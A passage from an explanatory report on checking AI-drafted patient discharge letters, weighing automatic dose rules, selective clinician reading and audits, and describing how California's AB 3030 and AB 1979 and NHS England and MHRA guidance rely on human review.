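The total is 704, compared with 200 when clinicians read everything. Even if reviewers corrected every flagged letter perfectly, the check would need to catch 80% of the dangerous letters to match full reading. The judges that DeLucia and colleagues tested on chatbot answers would also have saved clinicians little reading.

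Automatic checks are more promising as an addition to reading. Claim checking can point the doctor to a sentence that the record does not support, and simple rules can catch some errors without a language model. For example, the software could block a letter that contains a dose not in the record or omits a medicine on the "stop" list. These two rules would catch the 50 mg of warfarin and the missing aspirin, but they need a medicines list that software can read, which the Dresden hospital did not have.

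Clinicians could read the riskiest parts closely and skim the rest. The Tübingen study offers some support for this. A doctor who closely read only the sentences to which GPT-4 had added information, about a quarter of the total, would have seen 71% of the false sentences. This would require software that can mark those sentences.

The same doctor would have found none of the missing items. To catch those, a reviewer has to note the medicines, appointments and warning signs in the record before reading the draft.

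In an audit, a second person with more time rereads a sample of letters that have already been sent. This is too late for the patients who received them, but it can show that a system or its reviewers have got worse. An audit of 300 letters will probably find a critical error if 1% of letters still contain one, but probably not if only 0.1% do. Four such audits a year would take about 300 hours at 15 minutes per letter, far less than the 5,000 hours of routine reading, but they can miss a problem that harms dozens of people a year.

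Audits are often recommended for software that listens to a consultation and writes the notes or letters. The National Health Service (NHS) calls this software ambient scribing or ambient voice technology. In the second version of its *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, NHS England told organisations to audit their clinical documents continually, and to collect and analyse their own monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. It published a third version on 29 July 2026. The advice to audit is sensible, but it is not evidence that audits reduce harm.

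These designs work best in combination. A hospital could use fixed text for the medicines section, let a model write the explanations, check every draft against the two dose and medicine rules, and ask the doctor to read the explanations closely. Researchers would have to test these steps together, because a doctor who knows software has checked the doses may stop looking at them.

### Rules that depend on human review

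Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 3030* (2024), hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write to patients about their health must begin each letter with a prominent notice that AI generated it. The letter must also explain how to reach a human member of staff. Letters that a licensed or certified health care provider has "read and reviewed" are exempt from both requirements. Legislators added this exemption by amendment, according to the Medical Board of California (2024). The law took effect on 1 January 2025 (*State Member Board Briefs*, 2025).

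The law therefore does not require anybody to review a letter. A Californian hospital could send Mrs Hill a letter nobody had read, as long as it included the notice and the contact details. The notice is a general warning of the kind Reiter and Osman described and does not identify which sentence may be wrong. The law does not cover messages about appointments and bills.

The statute also does not define "read and reviewed". It sets no minimum time and does not require the reviewer to open the patient's record. A doctor who glances at the draft for 20 seconds has arguably read and reviewed it, and the patient then does not get the notice that might have made her more careful. If the reviewer misses half the errors, the exemption could leave her worse informed than if the rule had applied.

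A newer Californian law, AB 1979, may limit letters sent unchecked. Governor Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026) reproduces the final text. Health facilities may not use AI to perform independently any clinical function that legally requires a professional licence. The ban excludes automated documentation and communication that involves no professional judgement, such as reminders or messages about an updated record. A notice that Mrs Hill's test result has arrived is clearly allowed. Choosing which warning signs to include in her discharge letter seems to involve judgement, but the law does not mention discharge letters.

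NHS England relies more directly on the reader. Its *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026) is a letter to the heads of NHS organisations, dated 29 July 2026 and signed jointly with the UK regulator of medical devices, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). It makes users responsible for reviewing, validating and approving the software's output before anyone relies on it for a patient's care. According to the letter, boards should also consider the risk of automation bias, train their staff, and secure contracts that let them monitor performance when the supplier updates the model. The letter does not set a standard for how thorough a review must be or how many errors reviewers may miss.

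The MHRA also considers human review when deciding which products are medical devices, which must meet safety regulations. Its *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) gives the example of a product that drafts a discharge summary or letter from the patient's record for a clinician to review and edit. The MHRA does not consider this a medical device, provided the software is not meant to recommend anything new that would affect the clinician's decisions. It does consider a product a device if it saves its notes without review, decides which tests the patient needs and orders them. The letter example does not mention explanations for a lay reader, so it is unclear how the MHRA would treat a system that adds them.

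The MHRA also ranks warnings as the weakest way to reduce a risk, and expects manufacturers to change the design or add other protections first. By that standard, manufacturers should use the fixed text and automatic rules described above before relying on a notice at the top of the letter.

The decision departs from earlier NHS policy. Suppliers previously had to register their products as medical devices in the lowest risk class to join the NHS list, and the second version of the guidance treated software that summarises conversations as a likely medical device. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports that doctors and patient advocates were dismayed, because the decision leaves doctors to judge the accuracy of products they have not been trained to assess.

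The Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* adds that responsibility for mistakes will now fall more heavily on individual clinicians and hospitals. It argues that software which summarises a consultation already makes judgements about what is important enough to include. The MHRA treats the same step as paperwork that a clinician will check. How much this difference matters depends largely on the share of omissions that reviewers miss. If Mrs Hill's doctor notices that the draft has left out the aspirin, the software has only saved some typing. Otherwise, it has determined what the letter tells her about her medicines.
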